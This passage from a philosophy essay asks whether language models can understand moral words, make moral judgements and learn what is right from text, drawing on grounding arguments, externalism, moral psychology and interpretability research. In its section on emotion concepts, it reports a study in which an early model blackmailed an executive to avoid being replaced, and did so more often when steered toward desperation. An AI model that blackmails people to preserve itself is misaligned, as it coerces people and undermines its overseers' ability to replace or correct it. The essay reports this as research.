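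*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed his problem only at symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rule, whereas Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad also thought his problem could be solved, and *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his solution. The machine would form internal copies of what its senses receive, then reduce them to the features that distinguish one category from another. The names of these categories would be its elementary symbols, and it could build the rest of the language by combining them. For example, someone who has learned "horse" and "stripes" by looking can learn "zebra" from being told that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

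On this account, a machine can understand the word "cruelty" without perceiving cruelty, provided that the word's definition eventually leads to words the machine has connected to experience, such as "hit" and "cry". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad distinguishes direct grounding through the senses and movement from indirect grounding through words. A model that has only read text has no directly grounded words on which to build indirect grounding. Harnad also contrasts Turing's test with a stricter one that requires a machine to match people's sensory and physical abilities as well as their conversation. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded.

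### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They claimed that a system that learns only from form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", so more text would not help. Slides reproduced in the University of Washington's *Neural language models* give their definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is the relationship between form and something outside language, and understanding an expression is working out what the speaker intended to communicate.

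Bender and Koller illustrated the argument with two English speakers, A and B, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict B's replies, so it starts answering A in B's place. When A describes a pretty sunset, the octopus can pass as B with a reply about lava lamps. When A explains how to make a coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" is good enough. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a stick and asks what to do. To show how the octopus might fail, Bender and Koller gave the question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and one of its replies was "The bear is chasing me!"

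According to Bender and Koller, the octopus's earlier replies seemed meaningful only because A made sense of them. The same would be true of its replies about moral matters. If A confessed to hiding food from B, the octopus might reply "you should have told me" because B had used those words before, even though the octopus had never gone hungry or trusted anyone.

The bear example is no longer good evidence for Bender and Koller's conclusion, because current models give sensible advice about bears. People have written plenty of such advice, and a model can adapt it to someone who has only a stick. They can reply that their argument was about what is possible in principle, and that better predictions are still predictions of form. But that reply depends mostly on their definition of meaning. If meaning is a relation to something outside language, and a system has access only to language, it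 is easy to conclude that the system cannot learn meaning. They still have to show that text carries too little information about that relation.

In Bender and Koller's second example, a model is trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, but never on what any of them did when someone ran it. It would be unfair to ask this model for a program's output, because nothing in its training shows what the instructions make a computer do. The example is persuasive as they describe it, but ordinary text also includes people's accounts of what happened when they ran a program or after they broke a promise. These accounts do not put a model in contact with the events, but they contain a great deal of evidence about how words relate to them.

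In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the most familiar name for this criticism. The phrase suggests a system that combines words according to how probably they occur together, without reference to what they mean. It is misleading if it suggests that models only repeat what they have read. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite evidence that models produce text found nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They also argue that although training rewards prediction, a model may do more than predict. However, a system could produce original sentences without understanding them, so this evidence does not answer the octopus argument.

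### Meaning as a role in inference

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that meaning depends largely on how concepts relate to one another. Millière and Buckner explain that this reply draws on conceptual role semantics, which identifies a concept's meaning with its role in a wider system of inferences. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and so is "justice", although nobody can point at it. Text contains abundant evidence about how concepts relate because the people who wrote it were using them.

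The theory fits "cruel" fairly well. A competent speaker infers that a cruel act probably hurt someone, that an unforeseeable accident was not cruel, and that whoever acted cruelly owes an apology. A model that draws these inferences in unfamiliar cases has much of what people ordinarily look for when checking whether someone understands the word.

But Millière and Buckner set out well-known difficulties with the theory. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to every other word, a change anywhere in the system might alter all the meanings. Inferences between words also may not determine what would make a sentence true. Ned Block's version of the theory also includes a concept's links to sensory inputs and behaviour, which have no obvious equivalent in a model that only reads and writes. The statistical relations a model learns may also only imitate inferences.

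### Reference inherited from other speakers

A different reply starts from the fact that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks are not about anyone. They also imagine Luke, a student in a logic class, who reads the same words in a short article and sends them in a text message. Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano before, and the sentence is false because Kurt Gödel proved the result. Yet Luke has still made a claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

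Luke's beliefs cannot explain this, because his only substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, from speaker to speaker, to Peano himself. They follow the externalist philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In one of Putnam's examples, many people cannot tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", the statement is false, because the speaker's word "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

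The same could be true of a language model. Its training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, so the model's own words may refer to those things too, even if it cannot trace the connection. Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and learns to exchange messages on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, although he is even more isolated from the world than Luke.

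Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. That depends on whether a model belongs to the right linguistic community, which may require it to intend to use words as others do. Ants have no such intention, and whether a model has one is unclear. Millière and Buckner describe several replies to this problem. One is that a model does not need the intention, because its design ensures continuity with earlier usage. Another is that even mechanical repetition can pass reference on. Neither easily explains how a model can invent a name for part of a picture it has just drawn, because that name has no earlier usage.

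Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a model understands moral words. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him, and a model's word "cruel" could likewise refer to cruelty even if the model understood cruelty poorly or not at all. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything.

### Cappelen and Dever's defence

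Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think critics are wrong to demand an explanation of how an AI system's words refer to things before accepting that ChatGPT talks about the world (*Going Whole Hog*, 2025). They used externalism to give such an explanation in an earlier book, but no longer think one is needed. Nobody has a complete and uncontroversial theory of how people's words refer to things either, yet everyone knows that people can talk about Paris.

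Critics argue that understanding requires grounding, that ChatGPT lacks grounding, and that it therefore does not understand. Cappelen and Dever start from the observation that ChatGPT can say that Paris is the capital of France, and conclude that if this requires grounding, ChatGPT must have it. They also think that billions of conversations with real systems are far better evidence than a few people's reactions to Bender and Koller's "weird little story about an octopus". Bender and Koller had noted that the octopus could not pick out the right object if someone showed it several. Cappelen and Dever call this an "insane standard" for reference, since people who cannot recognise a beech would fail it too.

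Cappelen and Dever are right that a philosophical theory can be less certain than the observation it is supposed to explain. But users' impressions are useful evidence only if users would notice when understanding was missing, and people tend to assume that things that talk have minds. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect such assumptions. If a billion conversations share the same source of error, their number does little to correct it. A user who reports that ChatGPT "saw that it would be cruel" may be describing ChatGPT's understanding or projecting their own onto it.

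### Models that see and act

The grounding objection was directed at systems that had only text. Developers now train many leading models on images as well, and let them use tools to search the web, run programs and send messages. An octopus with a camera could connect the word "coconut" with coconuts. A model that can run a Java program can find out what the program does. In their slides, Bender and Koller themselves call for tasks that connect language to reality or interaction, and accept that models trained on such tasks "don't have to learn from form alone".

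Their argument from form therefore does not apply directly to these models, though how much the models have learned from images and actions is a further question. Searle would still object, because an image reaches a model as a list of numbers, which he would regard as more squiggles, as he did the signals from the robot's camera. The models only partly meet Harnad's requirements, since recognising a photograph of a dog takes far less than a human being's full sensory and physical abilities.

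Tools also help answer a related objection from Murray Shanahan, whom Cappelen and Dever quote. He argues that nothing can have beliefs about the world unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world. In reply, Cappelen and Dever describe telling ChatGPT about a bag of 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. It was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random was red. When they added that the marble was small, it lowered its confidence, because the only small marble was blue. This shows that ChatGPT could update on evidence, but that evidence came from the user. A model that checks a website or runs a program gets evidence that does not depend on the user's report.

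Fine-tuning may also give a model's internal states the function of representing the world. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that predicting text does not do this, but that training on human preferences can, when it favours states that track the facts. For a moral answer, raters would have to prefer the answer because it fits the facts of the case, not just because it sounds kind.

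### "Cruel" and "wrong"

Images and tools help more with some moral words than with others. "Cruel" both describes an act and condemns it, and philosophers call such words "thick". A teacher could begin to explain cruelty by pointing to someone tormenting a dog, but describing the act is not enough for every case. A dentist also causes pain, and so might an honest opinion of a friend's novel. Deciding whether the opinion is cruel means asking whether the pain was necessary and whether the speaker cared about it. Some philosophers think nobody could apply the word reliably to new cases without grasping why people condemn cruelty.

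"Wrong" is a "thin" word because it condemns an act but describes very little of it. Breaking a promise, poisoning a well and cheating in an exam share no appearance that a teacher could point to. A child who watches someone kick a dog sees the kick and hears the yelp, but does not see the wrongness as a separate thing. If understanding a word required perceiving an example of what it names, people would have as much trouble with "wrong" as machines do.

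Inherited reference might still work for "wrong" if the word names a property that a speaker can refer to without recognising it. The philosopher Richard Boyd defended a theory of this type. Geirsson's *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) explains that the theory borrows from the causal theory of names, and illustrates it with a simple version in which "right" refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's practices of praise and blame. If that property is maximising happiness, then "right" refers to maximising happiness, even for speakers who have never heard of the theory. A language model could then inherit the reference of "right" the way Luke inherited the reference of "Peano".

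### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked Boyd's theory by adapting another of Putnam's thought experiments. Putnam had imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". When a visitor from Earth says "this isn't water" and a local says "this is water", both are right, because they use the word for different substances.

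Suppose that maximising happiness regulates how people use "right" on Earth, while respect for certain duties, including honesty, regulates how people use it on Moral Twin Earth. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that people on both planets use "good" and "right" in the same practical way. They are disposed to act on their judgements about what is right, and usually treat those judgements as especially important in deciding what to do.

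A visitor from Earth says it would be right to praise a friend's dreadful novel if this would make everyone happier. Her host says it would not be right, because it would be a lie. If "right" worked like "water", the two would be talking about different properties and both could be correct. But they seem to disagree, since one favours telling the lie and the other opposes it. Horgan and Timmons argue that Boyd's theory cannot account for this. The two uses of "right" share a role in guiding action, so many philosophers think this role is at least part of the word's meaning.

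*Good on Twin Earth* (2014) considers the argument mistaken. It notes that Horgan and Timmons use the argument to defend noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements primarily express attitudes rather than describe facts. Jorn Sonderholm has argued that the intuitions the argument depends on are unreliable, which Horgan and Timmons dispute in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. One can also accept the point about guiding action without becoming a noncognitivist, for example by holding that the word's practical role helps determine which property it refers to.

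Language models complicate theories like Boyd's. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many linguistic communities because its text comes from so many places, which could make it indeterminate what some of its words refer to. If different properties regulate "right" in different communities, a model that learned from all of them might not refer to any one property. The problem is smaller if "right" gets its meaning from its practical role, because utilitarians and their critics use the word for much the same purpose even when they apply it to different acts.

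### From grounding to motivation

If guiding action is part of the meaning of "wrong", the relevant evidence of understanding is what a model does after concluding that an act would be wrong. Giving a text-trained model a camera will not supply what it lacks. A model that only continues documents may write "lying is wrong" in one document and a liar's sales pitch in the next, and neither commits it to anything. If a model can send emails, however, it can act on its verdict, for instance by declining to send a message it has judged deceitful.

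A critic therefore needs different arguments for different words. For "cruel", a critic can still argue that a model has too little contact with pain and injury to apply the word well, though this objection weakens as models gain other sources of information. For "wrong", the critic has to argue that nothing in the model gives its verdicts the practical role that people's moral verdicts have. Searle's argument, by contrast, is no stronger for moral words than for "hamburger", and it would apply equally to a robot that had lived among people for years.

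Inherited reference could at most put a model in Luke's position, which is not enough for giving moral advice. Defenders also need to show that the model draws the right inferences from words like "cruel" in unfamiliar cases. Whether they must show that its verdicts move it to act depends on what understanding "wrong" requires. It may be enough to know how the word guides other people, and text is an excellent source for that because people have written at length about resisting temptation, feeling guilty and refusing to take part. But if speakers must be guided by the word themselves, a model could describe all of this accurately without understanding "wrong".

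## The objection that moral judgement needs feeling and agency

A model that refuses to send a deceitful email has acted on its verdict, but a critic may still doubt that deceit matters to it. Several philosophers hold that a being to which nothing matters cannot be a moral agent, and some add that it cannot make moral judgements at all, however well it uses the word "wrong". Some think machines lack consciousness, others the right kind of motive, and others a life that would give their words authority. A machine might have one of these without the others, so each argument needs its own answer.

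### The argument from consciousness

Jefferson objected in 1949 that a machine could signal grief without feeling any. More recent philosophers have tried to explain why this lack of feeling would matter for morality. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, starts from the idea that moral agents are accountable for what they do, so he requires them to choose freely and to know right from wrong. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, the man has not freely chosen what he does next. Knowing right from wrong includes seeing which facts make a moral principle relevant.

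Himma thinks both requirements presuppose consciousness, though neither mentions it. His main reason is that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. This argument works better for accountability than for judgement. A language model can often pick out the relevant facts and apply a rule to a clear case, and the point about pride and shame does not show that this requires consciousness.

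*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) tries to supply the explanation. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but experiences nothing. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms that help decide whom to hire or jail resemble moral zombies, and that neither is a moral agent.

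1. To act for a moral reason, a being must value something.
2. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. Therefore, algorithms cannot act for moral reasons, and they are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. A person who thinks about injuring someone may flinch, and the flinch both informs and motivates them. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz writes, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numbers for their weights. In her view, someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, but only because they have felt some other kind of pain.

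Véliz also expected machines' lack of feeling to show in their behaviour. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not hurting them, and the machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. An exception for vaccines would fix that case but not the next one. She added that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. This was a reasonable description of most of the software she discussed in 2021, such as spam filters and programs that assess job applicants. It does not fit current language models, which easily handle the vaccination case and often change their answers when a user gives them a good reason. But better performance does not weaken the premises about feeling, because they do not depend on what machines can do.

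*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) challenges those premises. Desire need not involve feeling, since a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling anything in particular. On a popular account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, so a machine could want strangers to be well off. It could also know a great deal about pain without feeling it, including how pain affects people's behaviour, that people in pain want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. People rely on this sort of knowledge when they judge that it is wrong to hurt an octopus, since they can't imagine what an octopus feels.

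Véliz can point out that the people who make that judgement have all felt pain. Semler accepts that every known being that understands morality is conscious, and that it is partly speculative to claim a being without consciousness could understand it. But Semler asks why a little experience of pain should be what allows someone to understand all other wrongs, including ones they have never suffered. Someone who has been in pain certainly knows something about it that a zombie doesn't, but it is less clear that anyone needs this knowledge to see that pain counts against an act. Véliz is probably right that nothing would be at stake for an unfeeling machine if the woman's foot went on hurting, but that does not settle whether the machine moved because of her pain.

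### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument in 2015, about autonomous weapons. They argued that even if these weapons chose their targets as well as human soldiers do, there would still be something wrong with using them.

1. Whoever decides to kill a person in war ought to do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
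3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. Therefore, there is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill, even if they choose well.

To support the first premise, they describe a racist who joins a just war because he wants to kill people of the enemy's ethnicity. He obeys every rule and kills only legitimate targets, yet many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight. An autonomous weapon would not hate anyone, so it is more like a sociopath who fights well but is unmoved by moral reasons. They think we should be uneasy about sending the sociopath too. They accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection, for instance if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

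*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) replies that real soldiers often fall short of the ideal. Ordinary troops are likely to act for the right reasons, but some will act out of hatred or revenge. A weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons may therefore be preferable, even if it cannot act for the right ones. The paper accepts the third premise and disputes only the policy conclusion drawn from it. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* disputes that there is an objection in principle.

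The third premise was also easier to accept in 2015. The weapons that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had in mind could not play chess well or hold a conversation, and nobody would have credited them with beliefs about what justifies killing. A language model can output that a man has dropped his rifle and that this is a reason not to shoot. A functionalist would say that the model has the required attitude if its internal representation of the surrender causes it to hold fire, which researchers can test. Someone who thinks attitudes must be conscious would disagree, but then the argument depends on the argument from consciousness and adds little to it.

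### Sparrow's argument from personal authority

In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man, Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Zack is a philosopher who has spent his career arguing that people should do what is best for the greatest number, although he has often put his own family first. Adam installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

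Sparrow considers this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would object if Adam had used an app to calculate mortgage payments or followed a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Any competent person could do that thinking for him, and if the advice was wrong, he could console himself that relying on it had been sensible. But if Adam comes to believe that he should not have let his father die, his remorse will be about his own decision. Sparrow borrows from the philosopher Raimond Gaita the idea that moral problems are personal in this way. That doesn't make them matters of opinion, because Adam would have had nothing to agonise over if every answer were equally good.

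Sparrow applies the idea to advice from machines.

1. Moral advice has authority only if the adviser can stand behind it.
2. Standing behind it requires a life that shows the adviser understands what is at stake, and a face and body that can express seriousness and remorse.
3. Machines have no such life, face or body.
4. Therefore, machines have no moral authority.

Sparrow concludes that teaching a machine ethics from a collection of ethical claims is a "non-starter", because the value of a claim depends partly on who is making it. The same remark may be profound from someone who has lived by it but banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow also thinks machines cannot face moral decisions of their own, since it makes no sense to imagine guilt ruining a machine's life.

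The example of Adam is a weaker objection to machines than it looks, because his mistake was to hand over the decision. He would have been just as shallow if he had phoned a wise old friend, done as he was told and slept just as well. Suppose he had instead asked a language model what he might be overlooking, and the reply had been that Zack did not live by his own theory, so the theory may be a poor guide to what he would want now. Adam could check this against his memories of his father, and the point would be just as relevant as if a friend had raised it.

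Sparrow accepts that a machine can help someone think in the way a book can. This concedes more than he suggests, because people have learned a great deal about grief and betrayal from novelists whose lives they know nothing about. His argument is stronger when someone has to take advice on trust. A friend who made the same choice about her own mother, and has lived with it for years, can offer Adam a kind of evidence that a model cannot honestly offer. But her face does not seem essential, since she would have much the same authority in a letter, or if an illness had paralysed her face.

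### Sentimentalists, rationalists and the amoralist

These arguments draw on an old dispute about what moral judgements are, in which sentimentalists tie them to emotion. David Hume, whom Véliz follows, held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, and that people call cruelty wrong because they feel disapproval when they consider it. If the judgement consists of that feeling, a machine without feelings cannot judge that cruelty is wrong and can only report or predict what others feel.

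Many later sentimentalists hold that judging an act wrong means judging that guilt or anger would be an appropriate response, which a person can do while feeling neither. Raffaele Rodogno, whose argument Semler discusses, thinks that even on this view machines fall short, because grasping the full meaning of "wrong" requires having moral emotions. He compares a machine to a blind woman with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She can make most of the inferences about red that sighted people make, but she cannot grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that she still has the concept of red and can learn that blue makes people calm.

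Rationalists believe that reason can discover what is right without relying on feeling. Immanuel Kant thought that someone who feels no sympathy can still recognise a duty to help and act on it. For a rationalist, then, a machine's lack of feelings doesn't rule out moral judgement. The machine would still have to reason rather than imitate reasoning, and Kant would also have required it to be free.

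Another dispute is about whether moral judgement requires motivation. According to internalists, anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to return a lost wallet is at least somewhat motivated to return it, even if she keeps it out of greed. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly calls moral judgements the place "where thought becomes practical". If internalists are right, a machine must have motives to make moral judgements, but it needs feelings only if motivation has to be felt. If a model kept writing that an act was wrong and then doing it anyway, with no sign of conflict, an internalist would conclude that it had not sincerely judged the act wrong.

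Externalists think that a person can make a moral judgement without feeling any motivation to act on it. Their standard example is the amoralist, who agrees that stealing is wrong and doesn't care. If such a person is possible, a machine could also judge well without any motive to act on its judgements. Following the philosopher R. M. Hare, some internalists reply that the amoralist uses "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. Many critics think language models use moral words in the same way.

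### Evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths are the closest human test case, because they feel little guilt or sympathy but have normal general intelligence. Researchers usually measure psychopathy with a checklist of twenty traits. An assessor scores each trait from 0 to 2 after interviewing the person and reviewing their records. If moral judgement depends on moral emotion, high scorers should judge abnormally. If they judge normally but don't care, they may be real amoralists.

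James Blair's 1995 study seemed to show that psychopaths make abnormal moral judgements. He read stories about schoolchildren to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British high-security hospitals. In some stories a child did something morally wrong, such as hitting someone, and in others a child broke a convention, such as by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually answer that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not. The other patients also drew this distinction, but the psychopaths did not.

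However, they erred by treating talking in class as wrong even with the teacher's permission, not, as one might expect, by treating hitting as acceptable. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to convince the staff that they had reformed. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often when giving reasons why an act was wrong, which is harder to explain by a wish to impress the staff.

Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to exaggerate in a 2012 study of 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy. They told the prisoners in advance how many of the acts on a list were moral transgressions, so that calling everything wrong would not help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, though IQ and scores on some groups of traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to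 say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong. But a prisoner could have done well by working out what other people think is wrong, which is what critics suspect the amoralist does.

Studies of moral dilemmas also found smaller differences than Blair did. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy people. All three groups judged it less permissible to harm someone through physical contact than from a distance, even when the harm would save more lives, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the others'. A 2018 meta-analysis by Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies with more than 4,000 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with poorer moral reasoning. The larger correlation means that psychopathy accounted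 for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's decisions.

The distinction between moral and conventional rules is disputed. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found in 2007 that many people thought it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when the practice was legal, but not today. Whipping clearly harms the sailor, yet these people judged it by the rules of the time, as they might judge a breach of a conventional rule such as not talking in class. If ordinary adults do this, failing to draw the distinction is poor evidence that someone lacks moral concepts.

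Philosophers disagree about what the psychopathy evidence shows. Véliz accepts that psychopaths can report what others consider wrong but thinks they have no moral convictions. She also cites research linking callousness in psychopaths to a high tolerance for pain. Semler suggests that psychopaths may be moral agents who are bad at being moral, or that they fail because they govern themselves poorly rather than because they lack sympathy. The studies of dilemmas make it hard to argue that people need strong guilt and sympathy to reach ordinary moral verdicts. But psychopaths feel pain, pleasure and anger, and they grew up among other people, so they are weak evidence about a machine that has never felt anything.

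### Emotion concepts in a language model

Whether language models feel anything is unknown, but researchers have found emotion-related patterns inside them. For *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories. They then worked out a direction in that activity, or "emotion vector", for each word, much as Yu and colleagues did for moral concerns.

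These vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When a user reported taking a painkiller, activity along the "afraid" vector rose as the stated dose went from safe to dangerous, with the rest of the message unchanged. Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), includes an example that is close to a moral emotion. A user asked for help increasing a product's use among young, lower-income people who already spent heavily, and the "angry" vector became active as the model recognised that the request was harmful.

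The vectors also affect behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Increasing activity along the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would turn an even choice into one the model makes about 77 per cent of the time. Doing the same with the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points. In another test, an early version of the model could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and it did so 22 per cent of the time. Increasing "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised this to 72 per cent.

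Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say the patterns do not imply subjective experience. They also found no lasting pattern of activity that would amount to a mood of the model's own. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next bit of text, so while the model is writing a story they may represent a character's feelings. Anthropic reports that the model acquired the vectors in pretraining, where predicting what an angry customer will write requires some grasp of anger. Later training changed when they became active. *When emotion descriptors fail AI native functions of emotion* describes a separate study in which Wang and colleagues looked for the components of language models that produce emotional expression.

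Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They see nothing like this in Claude, whose emotion vectors affect its output as any other feature of the context might. They also find it suspicious that each emotion has one consistent pattern in Claude, because brain studies show that the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. In their view, the vectors represent emotion concepts. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also describes the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

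Goldenberg and Gross do not think emotion requires a body or conscious feeling. They accept that a frightened crowd can have a collective emotion, and would also attribute emotion to a language model if its emotion-like states caused sustained changes in how it processed information. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but it varies the weight it gives to different parts of a conversation. Researchers could therefore test the objection by measuring whether a "desperate" state concentrates that weight on fewer parts, and for how long. A positive result would matter to functionalists about emotion, but Véliz would still want to know whether the model felt anything.

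### Lazar's question about sentimentalism

Lazar asks whether a machine that was morally competent but not sentient would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He also asks whether sentimentalism would gain support if the machine's moral judgements depended on functional equivalents of emotions. The answers depend on the kind of sentimentalism.

A Humean who defines moral judgement as a feeling would say that an unfeeling machine is not judging, however good its answers are. Those answers could not refute this view, though they might make the definition look arbitrary. They could count against Rodogno's view, which is about what someone without moral emotions is unable to do. His view would be much harder to defend if an unfeeling machine could use "wrong" as well as thoughtful people do in unfamiliar cases, including cases about when guilt is appropriate.

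Sentimentalists could still reasonably reply that language models learned from people who have feelings, much as a blind person learns from the sighted that tomatoes are red. The models' success would show that a learner can pick up the results of human sentiment without sharing it, but not that there could have been moral judgements to learn if nobody had ever felt anything.

Finding emotion vectors in a model isn't enough to establish Lazar's other possibility, since a model that predicts human writing would have them whether or not its moral verdicts relied on them. A better test would be to suppress the vectors for guilt, anger and compassion and see whether the model's moral verdicts got worse while its answers about law or etiquette stayed the same. Even if that happened, the model might only have copied a human habit of judging emotionally, which a rationalist could regard as a bad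 habit.

### Judging well and being responsible

Much of the case against machines as moral agents is about responsibility, but a being can judge well without being fully responsible. In England, a court cannot convict a nine-year-old of theft, but the child can know that stealing is wrong and explain why. The same may be true of a machine. If the model in the case of the dreadful novel gives the right advice because the friend's income is at stake, it has judged well, even if nobody could sensibly punish it for bad advice.

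Véliz resists this separation because she thinks being a moral agent is the same thing as being responsible for one's moral actions. But one of her main worries is the practical one that if people blame algorithms, those who designed, commissioned and used them may escape blame. She also says that locking up a robot that does not value its freedom would be "mere staging". These are good reasons not to hold machines responsible, but not to deny that their judgements are sound.

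Blame might still serve some of its functions with machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will make mistakes and should therefore be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond appropriately. A robot that did this would be easier to correct. Himma would say, though, that it could not deserve the blame unless it could feel shame. Semler allows that praise meant to make someone happy would be wasted on an unconscious agent, but thinks such an agent could still be praiseworthy for doing the right thing for the right reason.

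In 2020 the philosophers Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe argued that the debate about artificial moral agents is conceptually confused and of little practical use, because it is stuck between a standard view of agency and a functionalist one. They proposed asking instead how far machines should take part in human practices that normally assume the participants are moral agents. Such practices include giving advice, making promises, testifying in court and serving a sentence, and a machine might have a place in some but not others.

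Véliz finds this unsatisfying, since people ask whether machines are moral agents because so much depends on the answer in practice. But the answer may differ from one practice to another. An adviser needs good judgement, and it helps if the person receiving the advice can check the reasons. Someone who makes a promise must be able to keep it, and usually to make amends if they don't. Punishment makes little sense unless the one punished can suffer or lose something it values. Feeling and motive therefore matter for some practices and not others, and a machine without feelings is much more plausible as an adviser than as a target of punishment.

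## The objection that text records opinion, not what is right

An adviser also needs to be right. Someone could accept that a language model understands moral words, set aside the question of feeling, and still doubt that it can learn from text what is right. Text contains people's opinions about right and wrong, and a system that learns to predict text learns those opinions, including the bad ones.

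### From "is" to "ought"

In 1740 David Hume complained that writers on morality would describe what is the case about God or human affairs and then switch to what ought to be, without explaining the change. Philosophers now usually treat this as a point about logic, namely that claims about what people think or do never entail, by themselves, a claim about what is right. Even if nearly everyone who has written on the question thinks it is wrong to lie to a friend about his novel, it does not follow that the lie is wrong.

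Inferring what is right from what people write is reasonable if people who write about moral questions are usually right about them. A patient who knows only that most doctors consider a drug safe has good reason to think it is, because doctors have ways of finding out. A machine can therefore learn what is right from text despite Hume's gap, but only if the writers are reliable, and counting their opinions cannot show that they are.

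### What a label leaves out

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe what a system like Delphi can learn. Its training data consist of pairs, each containing a situation s and an annotator's judgement j. Training uses the same penalty as in pretraining, which for each pair is

−log p(j | s)

where p(j | s) is the probability the model gives to that judgement after reading the situation. At best, the model's answers would match a poll of the people who supplied the judgements, at the time they supplied them. It would be clearer to write p(j | s, A), with A standing for the annotators. Nothing in the formula depends on whether j is correct.

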